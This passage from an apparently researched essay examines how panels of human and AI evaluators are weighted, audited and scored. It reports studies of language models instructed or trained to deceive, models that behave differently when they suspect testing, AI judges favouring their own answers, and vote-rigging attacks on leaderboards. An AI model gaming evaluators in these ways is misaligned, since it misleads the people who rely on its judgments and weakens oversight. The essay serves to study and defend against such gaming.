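Even if honesty earns more weight on average, an honest evaluator can lose weight through bad luck. If two reviewers who are each right 80% of the time share only four items, the standard deviation of their agreement rate is 23 percentage points. That is larger than the 18-point gap between their expected agreement rate and that of two people who guess.

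Organisers here need scores that reliably reflect the quality of an evaluator's actual reports, a property Burrell and Schoenebeck call measurement integrity. They tested it on students who grade each other's work from 0 to 10. They simulated classes of 500 students, each grading four submissions per assignment for up to 15 assignments. They also used 10,857 real grades from four semesters of a university algorithms course.

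One of the simplest measures of quality performed best in the simulations. It scored each student by the squared distance between their grades and the average grade each submission received. With enough assignments, these scores correlated almost perfectly with the students' true accuracy. Most published peer prediction methods did much worse. The results on real grades were similar but noisier.

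But the simple score is also easy to game. Burrell and Schoenebeck simulated a class of 100, switched one honest student to a different strategy, and recorded how far that student rose or fell in the ranking. Under the simple score, students could reliably rise by moving their grades towards the typical one. For example, if submissions usually get a 7, a student who thinks a submission deserves a 3 would report a 5. Giving everyone a 10 also worked well once most of the class was doing it.

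The most useful compromise added a statistical model of how students grade, including whether each tends to be harsh or generous. One such method almost never rewarded the strategies that Burrell and Schoenebeck tried, and it still measured quality better than most other methods. It requires a reasonable model of the evaluators, which is easier to find for student grading than for new kinds of AI judge.

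They also tried a score much like Budescu and Chen's contribution. Even with the true grades, it did not measure the quality of students' reports as well as the best methods did. This is not very surprising, since a grader's contribution also depends on the other graders. An organiser who wants to know how accurate someone is should measure that directly.

There is some evidence that peer prediction improves real work. Burrell and Schoenebeck describe an experiment in which students on an artificial intelligence course graded quizzes for extra credit. Students whose credit depended on a peer prediction score graded more accurately than those under simpler schemes. The experiment did not show whether they worked harder or stopped misreporting.

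### A weak model that scores stronger ones

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen adapted peer prediction to written answers from language models. Several models, called participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, can be much weaker than they are. It estimates the probability of one participant's answer, the target, before and after reading another's, the source. The source earns

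log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

If the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 0.2 to 0.4, the source earns log 2 = 0.69. If it lowers the estimate to 0.1, the source loses the same amount. Each participant's total covers all targets and experts. The expert only has to predict what another model wrote, not decide who is right.

Qiu and colleagues first assume that all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. They prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward. They consider the assumption of shared beliefs unrealistic, since models may learn from different data, so they prove a second result for models whose beliefs differ by a limited amount and are drawn independently from the same population. If there are enough participants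 and experts, nobody can expect to gain more than a small amount by misreporting.

"Enough" can be a large number. Their sufficient condition for both participants and experts is

(16K/ε) × log(K/ε + A/δ),

where K measures how much beliefs can vary, ε is the gain that the organiser will tolerate, A is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With K = 2, ε = 0.1, four possible answers and δ = 5%, this comes to about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. Smaller panels may work too, but the theorem does not cover them. The training experiment used four participants and one expert.

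In that experiment, the participants were four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. One copy was instructed to deceive. The expert had only 135 million parameters. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects. Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8B model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer with the higher peer prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the training used no answer key. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

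The result is encouraging, but three of the four participants were honest, so agreement usually indicated the right answer. The researchers also collected the answer pairs in advance. A model that generates new answers during training and immediately receives their scores would have more chances to find ones that fool the expert.

### Why a weaker expert did better

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest from deceptive copies of the same model. They compared peer prediction with a judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10. The judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size.

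They explain that a capable expert can often work out the answer and predict the target without help, so what the source says matters little. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so an honest answer helps it a lot and a deceptive one misleads it badly.

The trend has exceptions. The next table shows how often an honest copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B model scored higher than a deceptive copy, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

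| Expert | Honest copy scored higher |
|---|---|
| SmolLM, 360 million parameters | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 74.1% |

An honest answer can also be wrong. In a test with participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between peer prediction scores and correct answers was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. For the 7-billion-parameter judge, the correlation with correct answers was 0.24. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert by trying several on a small set of questions with known answers, so in practice the method still needs some ground truth.

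Results also varied by subject. When they compared average scores with average accuracy across topics, the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suspect that models' prior beliefs differ less in science, but did not test this.

Peer prediction also took two to three times as much computing time as an ordinary judge, using 20 to 80 hours on a graphics processor for about 37,000 questions. All of the models tested are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so we don't yet know whether the trend holds for much stronger participants.

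### Evaluators with the same blind spots

Shared mistakes can give the wrong evaluators higher peer scores. The following calculation is new, but it uses the average error correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured among AI judges.

Suppose a panel has three AI judges, each right 80% of the time, and one person who is always right. Half of the items are correct, and the AI judges' errors correlate at 0.39. Any two AI judges are both wrong on 10.2% of items, instead of the 4% expected if their errors were independent. They agree 80.5% of the time, so they score 0.305 against each other. The person agrees with each AI judge 80% of the time and scores 0.300.

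Averaged over all their colleagues, the AI judges score 0.303 each and the person scores 0.300. An organiser who kept the three highest scorers would drop the only evaluator who never makes a mistake. If the person were right 90% of the time, still more often than any of the AI judges, the gap would widen, with the person scoring 0.24 and the AI judges 0.28 each.

Unlike contribution weights, peer prediction gives more credit to evaluators who repeat each other, which gives them a reason to open duplicate accounts. Suppose three honest reviewers are each right 80% of the time, and someone who knows nothing joins with two accounts that always give the same random answer. The two accounts score 0.50 against each other and zero against everyone else, an average of 0.125, while the honest reviewers average 0.09. If weights are proportional to these scores, the newcomer gets 48% of the total weight.

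Scores that use an expert's predictions have the same weakness in principle. If two models share a misconception, reading one model's wrong answer makes the other's easier to predict, so both earn credit for their wrong answers. In the length example, with an expert that knows how the reports are related, two honest reviewers who are right 80% of the time would also earn only 0.07 on average, while two who report only length would earn 0.69.

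Qiu and colleagues tested something close to this by varying how many of the four participants were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest participants, but when there were two or three deceivers, they scored better. With a much weaker expert, honest participants still scored better when half of the participants were deceptive, and results were mixed when three of the four were.

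They also tested whether the method merely rewards similarity. Using models from different families, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive ones, they again found that weaker experts did better. The trend also appeared with a model that ordinary RLHF training had taught to mislead people, without instructions to deceive. These tests are useful, but deceptive models can invent different false answers, whereas models that share a misconception will tend to give the same one.

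A larger panel doesn't necessarily solve this. The theorem for models with different beliefs requires independent draws from a population, and ten models that learned from the same data may not count as ten draws. Even when the theorem applies, it only ensures that models report what they believe. If nearly all of them believe the same false statement, they will honestly agree on it. Wang and colleagues warn against using peer scores when forecasters discuss the questions first or are machines trained on similar data with similar methods. On such a panel, the organiser can't tell from the reports alone whether a lone dissenter is wrong or is the only one who is right, and so has to find out the correct answer to at least some of the items.

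## How many trusted checks keep the weights honest?

About 60 checked items are enough to tell a fairly accurate evaluator from one who guesses, but ranking two competent evaluators can take hundreds. Checks also deter deliberate misreporting if evaluators can't tell which items the organiser will check and stand to lose more than they could gain. Adding peer prediction doesn't always reduce the number of checks needed, and sometimes increases it.

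### Choosing and hiding the audit items

An audit item is an unmarked item, mixed in with the others, whose correct answer the organiser knows or will establish. The organiser can insert questions with known answers, or wait until all the reports are in, pick some items at random and ask a trusted expert to judge them. Evaluators can't recognise audit items that are picked after they report, but every check takes expert time. Questions with known answers take less expert time because the organiser can reuse them.

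If evaluators recognise the audits, they can be careful on those items and answer however they like on the rest. Suppose 20% of the items are audits and Ada recognises half of them. Only 11% of the items she doesn't recognise are audits, so her chance of being audited when she lies is about half what the organiser intended. Audits drawn from a small set of questions are easier to recognise, because people can remember the questions and tell each other. AI judges may recognise questions from a public benchmark if they saw it in training.

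The preference labels that developers use to train language models are particularly hard to audit. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that such comparisons often have no true answer, because people can legitimately prefer different responses. The finished model's performance doesn't reveal much about one labeler's work either, because it can only be measured late and reflects everyone's labels at once.

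In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) therefore look for comparisons with an obvious winner. They use a reward model (an AI model that predicts which of two responses people will prefer) and pick the pairs where its prediction is furthest from 50%. Among the 10% of pairs with the most certain predictions, human labels matched the prediction more than 90% of the time in most of the six data sets they examined. They suggest having human experts filter the list, and recommend using between a few tens and a hundred such questions.

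Liu and colleagues compared these hidden questions with a common type of attention check, which gives an instruction such as "select the first option". Among 90 paid annotators, they compared people who passed every check of each type with people who failed at least one. The difference in accuracy on the other items was larger with the hidden questions, so these were better at identifying careful workers. The comparison doesn't show that the hidden questions made anyone work harder.

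An organiser can use obvious questions to catch guessers, but not to learn much about who improves the panel, because nearly everyone who reads them gets them right. To set contribution weights, the organiser also needs to check ordinary items, including some on which the evaluators disagree.

### Making a lie cost more than it gains

An audit deters a lie if

audit probability × penalty > gain from lying.

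Suppose a false verdict about the tax scheme is worth as much to Ada as 10% of her weight. If the organiser takes away half her weight when an audit exposes the lie, the audit probability must be above 20% to deter her. If the organiser takes all of it, the probability must be above 10%. Under the multiplicative weights described earlier, with a learning rate of 0.035, she would lose only about 3% of her weight, so even checking every item would not deter her. If the verdict is worth more to her than all her weight, the organiser needs some other penalty, such as dismissal or a fine.

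Harsh penalties also hurt honest evaluators, because an audit shows that a report was wrong but not why. An honest evaluator who is right 80% of the time fails one audit in five. The effectiveness of a penalty therefore depends on how much more a dishonest or lazy evaluator can expect to lose than an honest one.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) derives how often an organiser must audit reports to make careful work worthwhile for reviewers who might otherwise guess. Suppose judging an answer properly takes $1 worth of effort, and the organiser pays $10 if an audit confirms the report. A careful reviewer is right 80% of the time and a guesser 50%, so care raises the expected payment on an audited item by 0.3 × $10 = $3. To make up for the $1 of effort, the organiser must audit at least a third of the items. With a $30 reward,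 auditing a ninth is enough.

The organiser can sometimes do fewer checks by letting the probability of a check depend on what the evaluator reports. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) considers students who grade each other's work as good or bad. In one example, 80% of the assignments are good, students and the teaching assistant are each right 90% of the time, and the reward is worth 25 times the effort. Students receive the reward only if the assistant checks their grade and agrees with it.

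A student who says "good" every time without reading anything agrees with the assistant 74% of the time. If the probability of a check is fixed, the assistant must check 50% of assignments to make honest work at least as rewarding as always saying "good". The best rule instead checks 10% of "good" grades and 29% of "bad" ones, which makes always saying "good" less rewarding. With three students per assignment, this reduces the share of assignments the assistant must grade from 50% to 18%. The rule sometimes ignores a grade the assistant has already given, because using it for every student would reward too many "good" grades.

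### Telling good evaluators from guessers

Suppose the organiser wants to distinguish an evaluator who is right with probability q from one who is right with a lower probability p, with a 5% chance of error either way. If the audit items are independent, the number needed is roughly

[1.645 × (√(p(1 − p)) + √(q(1 − q))) / (q − p)]².

The organiser needs 62 trusted checks to tell a guesser from an evaluator who is right 70% of the time, and can pass anyone who gets at least 38 right. The number of checks needed rises quickly as the evaluators' accuracy rates get closer.

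| Accuracy of the two evaluators | Audit items needed |
|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 13 |
| 50% and 70% | about 60 |
| 70% and 80% | about 200 |
| 80% and 85% | about 620 |

One audited item tests everyone who judged it, so a larger panel doesn't need more audits if all its members judge the same items. But about five out of 100 guessers would pass the test by luck. An organiser who checks 5% of the work also needs about 1,200 items to reach 60 audits.

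The calculation assumes that people don't adjust their effort to the test. Someone who could be right 80% of the time is almost certain to get at least 38 out of 62, so they could put in less effort, be right only 70% of the time, and still have about a 95% chance of passing. Liu and colleagues analyse this problem for workers who receive a bonus if they pass. To keep effort at the intended level, the organiser has to set the pass mark close to that level, but then luck still affects who passes.

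For workers who don't adjust their effort, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks exponentially as the number of audits n grows. For strategic workers, Liu and colleagues prove that it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 100 audits to 400 reduces the variance by a little more than half. Weights that rise smoothly with accuracy should reduce this problem compared with a single pass mark, because extra effort is always rewarded.

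### What paid labelers do

There is good evidence that some people who label AI training data cheat, though mostly to save effort. Internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc. describe a Scale AI program that was supposed to have experts help train Google's AI. Futurism reports that contributors flooded the program with gibberish, false information and GPT-generated text between March 2023 and April 2024, and many still got paid. A dozen audits per person would probably have caught the gibberish.

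AI-generated ratings are harder to catch. The OpenAI contractors in Cox's report lost their jobs for using AI, and the projects' internal rules forbid ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and even AI detectors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). But a labeler who pastes every question into a good chatbot may pass most audits, especially if the organiser used an AI model to pick questions with obvious answers. Labelers who use the same chatbot will also share its mistakes, so the panel will contain fewer independent opinions than the organiser thinks.

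A good record may not belong to the person doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts on AI training platforms, including Scale AI's Outlier. Someone who buys an established account on a weighted panel would get the weight its previous owner earned. Continued audits would eventually reveal a drop in accuracy, but an organiser who tests people only when they join would miss it.

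### Do audits work better with peer prediction?

Gao and colleagues argue that auditing some items and using peer prediction on the rest can require more audits than paying a flat rate for the unaudited items. Their argument depends on evaluators having something easy to agree on, such as an essay's length or number of grammatical errors.

The earlier example of reviewers who report length shows why. Two reviewers who are right 80% of the time each get a peer score of 0.18 if they work honestly, but 0.50 if both report only whether an answer is long. Suppose each would give up 0.03 points to avoid the effort of honest work. On audited items, the organiser uses the same scoring formula but compares each report with the correct answer, so honest work earns 0.30 and reporting length earns nothing.

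With flat pay for unaudited items, honest work is worthwhile if the audit probability a satisfies 0.30a > 0.03, so just over 10% is enough. With peer prediction on those items, two honest reviewers each earn

0.30a + 0.18(1 − a) − 0.03,

while two who report length each earn 0.50(1 − a). Honesty pays better only if a is above 56%. To make one reviewer give up reporting length while the other continues, the organiser would have to audit 66% of the items. Peer prediction rewards people for going along with the group, so the audits have to outweigh that reward as well as the cost of effort.

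Gao and colleagues prove that audits alone never need more checks than audits combined with peer prediction, for every peer prediction method they knew of that works without advance knowledge of how reports are related. They set a demanding requirement for the combination, which must make honesty the best equilibrium for everyone, or the only one. In the example, peer prediction meets a weaker requirement without any audits, since it keeps both reviewers honest if they already are.

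Students in a large class might not all settle on the same superficial feature, but they could combine several and still arrive at similar grades, according to a later summary by the same researchers, *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020). The summary also reports that the researchers used audits with flat pay in a large class over three years, and that the system worked well.

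*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes how general the result is. They object that Gao and colleagues fix the size of the payments in advance, although an organiser can always reduce the number of audits by paying more for each correct one. They also point out that the proof adds up separate payments for each item, whereas a tournament that pays people by rank can motivate them more cheaply. Finally, they object that the proof assumes everyone who makes no effort sees exactly the same thing.

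Xu and colleagues compared the methods by calculating what share of items an organiser would have to check to get the same effort for the same total pay. They simulated 50 workers who each judged 50 items, with error rates based on a real crowdsourcing task. At a fairly high level of effort, Correlated Agreement was about as good as checking slightly less than half of the items. A simple reward for matching answers was better than checking 60%. Peer prediction did much worse when everyone made little effort, because the reports it compared were then mostly noise.

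However, these simulated workers always reported what they saw, and those who made no effort guessed independently, so they could not all take the same shortcut, such as reporting length or giving the same answer every time. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts are a potentially strong objection to peer prediction, and give the example of people who judge whether a chatbot sounds authoritative instead of whether it is right. AI judges that all favor long or neatly formatted answers are closer to Gao and colleagues' assumption than to this simulation. For such a panel, it is probably safer to audit some items and give no peer reward on the others.

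Another way to combine the two is to audit a few evaluators and use them to check the rest, as in a method by Goel and Faltings that Zarkoob and colleagues describe. The method relies on evaluators behaving the same way on every item, so it would not stop someone who lies only about the items that matter to them.

### When most evaluators are dishonest

A small number of trusted ratings can be enough even if most of the panel is working against the organiser. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) study how to find the best items in a large collection when a fraction α of the raters are reliable. The other raters can collude, and they know how the reliable ones behave.

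1. Give each rater a random selection of items.
2. Use the overall pattern of ratings to estimate which items each rater would put at the top. The algorithm looks for a solution in which raters fall into a few groups with similar opinions.
3. Rate a small random sample of items yourself, after everyone else has finished.
4. Find the raters whose estimated top items do best on your own ratings, and combine their choices.

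Reliable raters roughly agree with each other, so they form one large group. If they make up a fraction α of all raters, there can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size. If a fifth of the raters are reliable, the organiser has to choose between at most five groups, which takes far fewer checks than testing thousands of raters one by one.

Without any trusted ratings, this would be impossible if reliable raters were in the minority. The attackers could form a group that looks exactly like the reliable one but ranks the items in a different order, and nothing in the ratings would show which group was right.

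To find the best fraction β of the items, with an average quality at most ε below the true best, the organiser needs on the order of

log(1/(αβε)) / (βε²)

trusted ratings. The number of raters doesn't appear in this formula. If α = β = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, it comes to about 2,800, ignoring constants, whether there are ten thousand raters or ten million.

The raters' workload is much less practical. The theorem requires each rater to rate on the order of 1/(βα³ε⁴) items, which is more than six million in this example. Steinhardt and colleagues say this number is probably higher than necessary. Their result is better evidence of how the organiser's work grows than of how many ratings a real panel would need.

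The theorem also assumes that reliable raters make independent errors and put items in roughly the same order as the organiser, though some can be harsher or more lenient than others. Panels of AI judges may well fail the independence condition. An attacker who can keep opening accounts reduces α, which increases both requirements.

### Why a better measure can lead to more gaming

More and better audits make an evaluator's score harder to game, but they don't always reduce gaming. Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, show that the effect depends on how scores turn into rewards. If scores set prices, such as wages, and most of the variation in scores comes from gaming, a partial improvement in the measure increases gaming. As people trust the score more, the reward for a high score rises faster than the effect of gaming falls. If a fixed number of places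 go to those who rank highest, improving the measure always reduces average gaming.

A simplified calculation, not taken from the paper, gives the same pattern. Suppose a score equals quality plus k times gaming, and people differ equally in both. Quality then accounts for a share 1/(1 + k²) of the variation in scores. If buyers pay for scores in proportion to this share, one more unit of gaming earns k/(1 + k²). If places go by rank, the benefit of gaming depends on how far it moves someone relative to the spread of scores, which is k/√(1 + k²).

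| Effect of gaming on the score (k) | Share of variation from quality | Reward for gaming when scores set prices | Reward for gaming when places go by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The two reward columns use different units, so only the changes within each column matter. When scores set prices, reducing k from 3 to 1 makes gaming more attractive, and only further improvement makes it less attractive.

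Contribution weights are closer to the case where scores set prices, because a higher contribution brings a larger share of the weight. The danger arises if the organiser responds to better audits by relying more on the weights. Budescu and Chen, for example, suggest mixing measured contributions with equal weights while records are short. If an organiser introduces better audits and then reduces the equal part, each point of measured contribution brings more weight, including points that come from exaggeration. The organiser can avoid this by keeping the mixture fixed while the audits improve.

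A panel that gives equal weight to a fixed number of top contributors, like Budescu and Chen's best inflation panel of six economists, is closer to the case where evaluators win places by rank. But competing for a place can also reward risky reports, as in the forecasting contests where an honest forecaster had little chance of coming first.

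## Can the model being judged influence whose judgment counts?

A model can influence whose judgment counts through the work it produces, and through related models or supporters who take part in the judging. Experiments have repeatedly found that AI judges favour their own answers. The evidence for leaderboard rigging comes from simulations. The idea that a model might behave well only on the items that set the weights is so far theoretical, although at least one developer has submitted one version of its model for testing and released another.

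### When one evaluator holds most of the weight

Contribution weights can leave a model with very few evaluators to please. In the earlier example, two of the four evaluators had weights of 85% and 15%, and the others had none. If evaluators' errors are independent and equally large, the effective number of evaluators is one divided by the sum of the squared weights:

1 / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 1.34.

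If the two evaluators' errors had the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured among AI judges, the number would be only 1.18.

Suppose a model gives an incorrect answer that appeals to the first evaluator, who reports 0.9, while the other three report 0.1. With equal weights, the panel's probability that the answer is correct is 0.30. With contribution weights, it is 0.78. If a developer trains the model on the panel's verdicts, training rewards whatever raises the weighted mean, and the first evaluator has 85% of the weight. The model can therefore learn to appeal to that evaluator without any information about the weights. This incentive follows from the arithmetic, but nobody seems to have trained a model on a contribution-weighted panel and measured the effect.

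If the model has learned to please one evaluator, later audits should lower that evaluator's weight, though slowly if the evaluator has a long good record. A cap on weights works immediately. If no evaluator can hold more than a share c of the total weight, the effective number of evaluators is at least 1/c, again assuming independent errors. A cap of 40% therefore guarantees an effective number of at least 2.5.

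In the example, two people with 40% each leave 20% of the weight unassigned, so the organiser has to bring back someone the rule had dropped. Giving that 20% to the evaluator who reported 0.6 raises the effective number to 2.8. But it also lowers the panel's probability for the event, which did occur, from 0.87 to 0.76, and the panel's score from 98.3 to 94.2.

### Good behaviour on the scored items

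Evaluators' weights are set by the scored items. If the model makes fewer mistakes on those items than elsewhere, the weights may favour evaluators who miss its mistakes.

Suppose a lenient reviewer gives every answer a 95% chance of being correct. A strict reviewer reports 0.8 for correct answers and 0.1 for incorrect ones. Budescu and Chen's rule gives them these weights:

| Share of scored answers that are incorrect | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer |
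|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 0% |
| 5% | 34% | 66% |
| 10% | 0% | 100% |

The strict reviewer gets some weight only if more than about 2% of the scored answers are wrong. If the model gets 5% of its ordinary work wrong but only 1% of the scored answers, the strict reviewer gets no weight, and the panel approves every mistake with 95% confidence.

Some evidence suggests that real judges differ in this way. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) edited records of AI agents at work so that some met the grading criteria and others subtly violated them. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly judged 15 of the 16 compliant records and 11 of the 16 with violations. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 12 of the compliant records and 14 of those with violations. An organiser who scored them only on compliant records would give Opus more weight, although it missed five violations and Gemini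 missed two. With so few records, chance could explain the difference.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, argued in October 2026 that fixed tests fail once a model notices it is being tested, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). It is unknown whether such suspicion has ever shifted weight towards the wrong evaluators.

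A developer can cause the same problem more simply by submitting a different model. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the version of Meta's Llama 4 that did so well on Arena's leaderboard in 2025 was not the one Meta released. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires developers to confirm in writing that a pre-release model is identical to the one they intend to release, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if it finds a difference. But as of April 2026, Arena let developers choose the standing instructions for a public model under test, so the tested set-up may still differ from the one customers use.

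Testing many versions creates a further bias. If ten versions are equally good and the errors in their ratings have a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest-rated one will look about 8 points better than it is. According to The Decoder, a 2025 study of developers' advantages on Arena therefore called for the site to keep every tested version visible and limit how many a developer can submit at once.

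Fresh items make it harder for a model to behave differently when it is being judged. The most reliable ones come from random audits of ordinary work, but these require many expert checks when mistakes are rare. If 5% of answers are incorrect, experts have to check about 400 to find 20 mistakes. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) suggests large pools of AI-written questions that the organiser retires after limited use. These questions cost little to produce, but someone still has to establish the right answers.

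An organiser can also add deliberate mistakes to the scored items, as Dev and colleagues did. In their study, human reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 AI-edited records with violations, but only two of the compliant ones. Adding too many mistakes also distorts the weights. In the example, when 10% of the scored items contain mistakes, the lenient reviewer loses all weight despite being more accurate on correct answers. The organiser can avoid this by weighting each kind of item by how common it is in ordinary work.

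### Models that judge their own answers

Some panels include the models they judge. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered the same questions, and each then ranked all six answers, including its own, without seeing which model wrote which. The researchers combined the rankings with the Kemeny–Young method, which finds the order that disagrees with the judges on as few pairs as possible. For a typical question, the combined ranking had a correlation of 0.57 with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena (now Arena), compared with 0.34 for the best single judge.

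On a general set of questions, each of the six models ranked itself higher than the other five ranked it, by 0.43 places on average. In mathematics, two of the six ranked themselves lower than the others did. Gao, Liu and colleagues conclude that combining the rankings largely removes the bias, because leaving out the models' rankings of themselves changed their average positions by at most about 0.3 places. But in mathematics, leaving them out changed the winner from a version of GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study gave each model's rankings equal weight and did not consider models that rank strategically.

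Newer models also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practising physicians and rank one another's anonymous answers. The average ranks below are derived from their results, where 1 is best.

| Model | Average rank from itself | Average rank from the other seven | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
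| Claude Opus 5 | 1.04 | 2.01 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.43 | 3.65 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.84 | 4.08 | 1.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.82 | 4.47 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.73 | 4.67 | 2.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.03 | 4.71 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.88 | 6.61 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.71 | 7.03 | 0.32 |

The average difference was 1.22 places. Perhaps an eighth of this arises because the other judges rank their own answers higher, which pushes everyone else's down. In 200 simulated patient consultations, the difference was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places. The study shows that models rank their own answers differently than other judges do, but it does not show whose ranking is right, because physicians have not finished reviewing the answers.

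With eight equal votes, self-preference had little effect on the overall ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth and Claude Sonnet 5 fifth, and they would swap places without self-votes. Self-preference could distort the ranking much more if the weights were unequal. If Sol held 85% of the weight and the other seven shared the rest, Sol's answers would have an average rank of 2.17, although the other seven ranked them between fourth and fifth on average.

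Contribution weights may not correct a judge's bias towards its own answers. A judge's average contribution covers every model it judges, including itself, so accurate reports on seven other models can hide a bias in its own favour. The organiser would need a separate record of how each judge rates its own answers.

Hiding the models' names doesn't remove self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, it fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Removing the grading criteria also made little difference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a stronger bias on outputs that the judge recognised as its own. This is compatible with the small effect of revealing names if the style that makes an answer recognisable is also what the judge likes. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) also found the bias in every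 model it tested on image captions.

The obvious remedy is to exclude a model and its relatives from judging that model's answers. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked answers from their own developer's two models 1.27 places higher than other judges did, though this figure includes each model's preference for itself. Relatives are not always easy to identify. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that function similarly to themselves, and these need not come from the same developer.

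If neither of a developer's two models may judge that developer's answers, six of the eight judges remain for each answer, and the two excluded may be among the best. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that mixing model families did not make errors independent, so the remaining judges may still make the same mistakes.

Excluding self-scores can also favour models that judge harshly. Suppose eight models judge each other on a scale of 0 to 5, and one gives every answer a point less than the others do. If judges skip only their own answers, seven of them score each answer, so the harsh judge lowers every other model's average by about 0.14 but not its own. In the medical study, only about 0.04 points separated Claude Sonnet 5 from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Organisers can avoid this advantage by using ranks or by adjusting for each judge's harshness. Raw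 scores can also hide self-preference. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher, because it was even harsher on the other models' answers.

### Developers and supporters who vote

Developers and their supporters can also vote on public leaderboards. One such leaderboard, Arena, had collected more than 10 million votes by June 2026, and its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). IT之家 reports that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October.

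Arena gives each model a rating. If two models have ratings a and b, the first should win a share eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) of the votes between them. All the ratings depend on each other, so a vote between two models can change the rank of a third.

Two studies in 2025 added rigged votes to simulations based on about 1.7 million real votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), which involved Chatbot Arena's developers, considered attackers who vote only when the target model appears, and so have to view many comparisons to find it.

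| Change in rank | Rigged votes | Comparisons viewed |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers could do better by voting on other pairs too. With 20,000 rigged votes, just over 1% of the total, models rose about ten places instead of four. Hundreds of votes could be enough for a smaller rise. Close rankings are fragile even without cheating. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes can change the top ranks.

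Neither team rigged the live leaderboard, and in January 2025 Chatbot Arena knew of no attempt to do so. The researchers tested several countermeasures:

- **Suspending repetitive voters.** This removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack that Min and colleagues tried. More general tests for unusual voting caught other attacks, but worked less well when attackers also cast ordinary votes.
- **Discarding surprising votes.** Ignoring a vote for the weaker model when the stronger one should win more than 70% of the time reduced the gain from about ten places to six or seven. It also discards honest votes. If the stronger model should win 71% of the time, the filter removes 29% of honest votes and leaves only those for the favourite, so a real change in quality is harder to see.
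- **Making attacks expensive.** Logins and limits on each account force attackers to obtain more accounts, though people may vote differently when they aren't anonymous. Rejecting reused questions would cost attackers about $2.20 per question, by the estimate in the study with Chatbot Arena's developers. Viewing 206,000 comparisons would then cost about $450,000, while an attack with no defences in place would cost about $440. The rule is weaker against a developer, who can recognise its own model's answers more easily than an outsider can.

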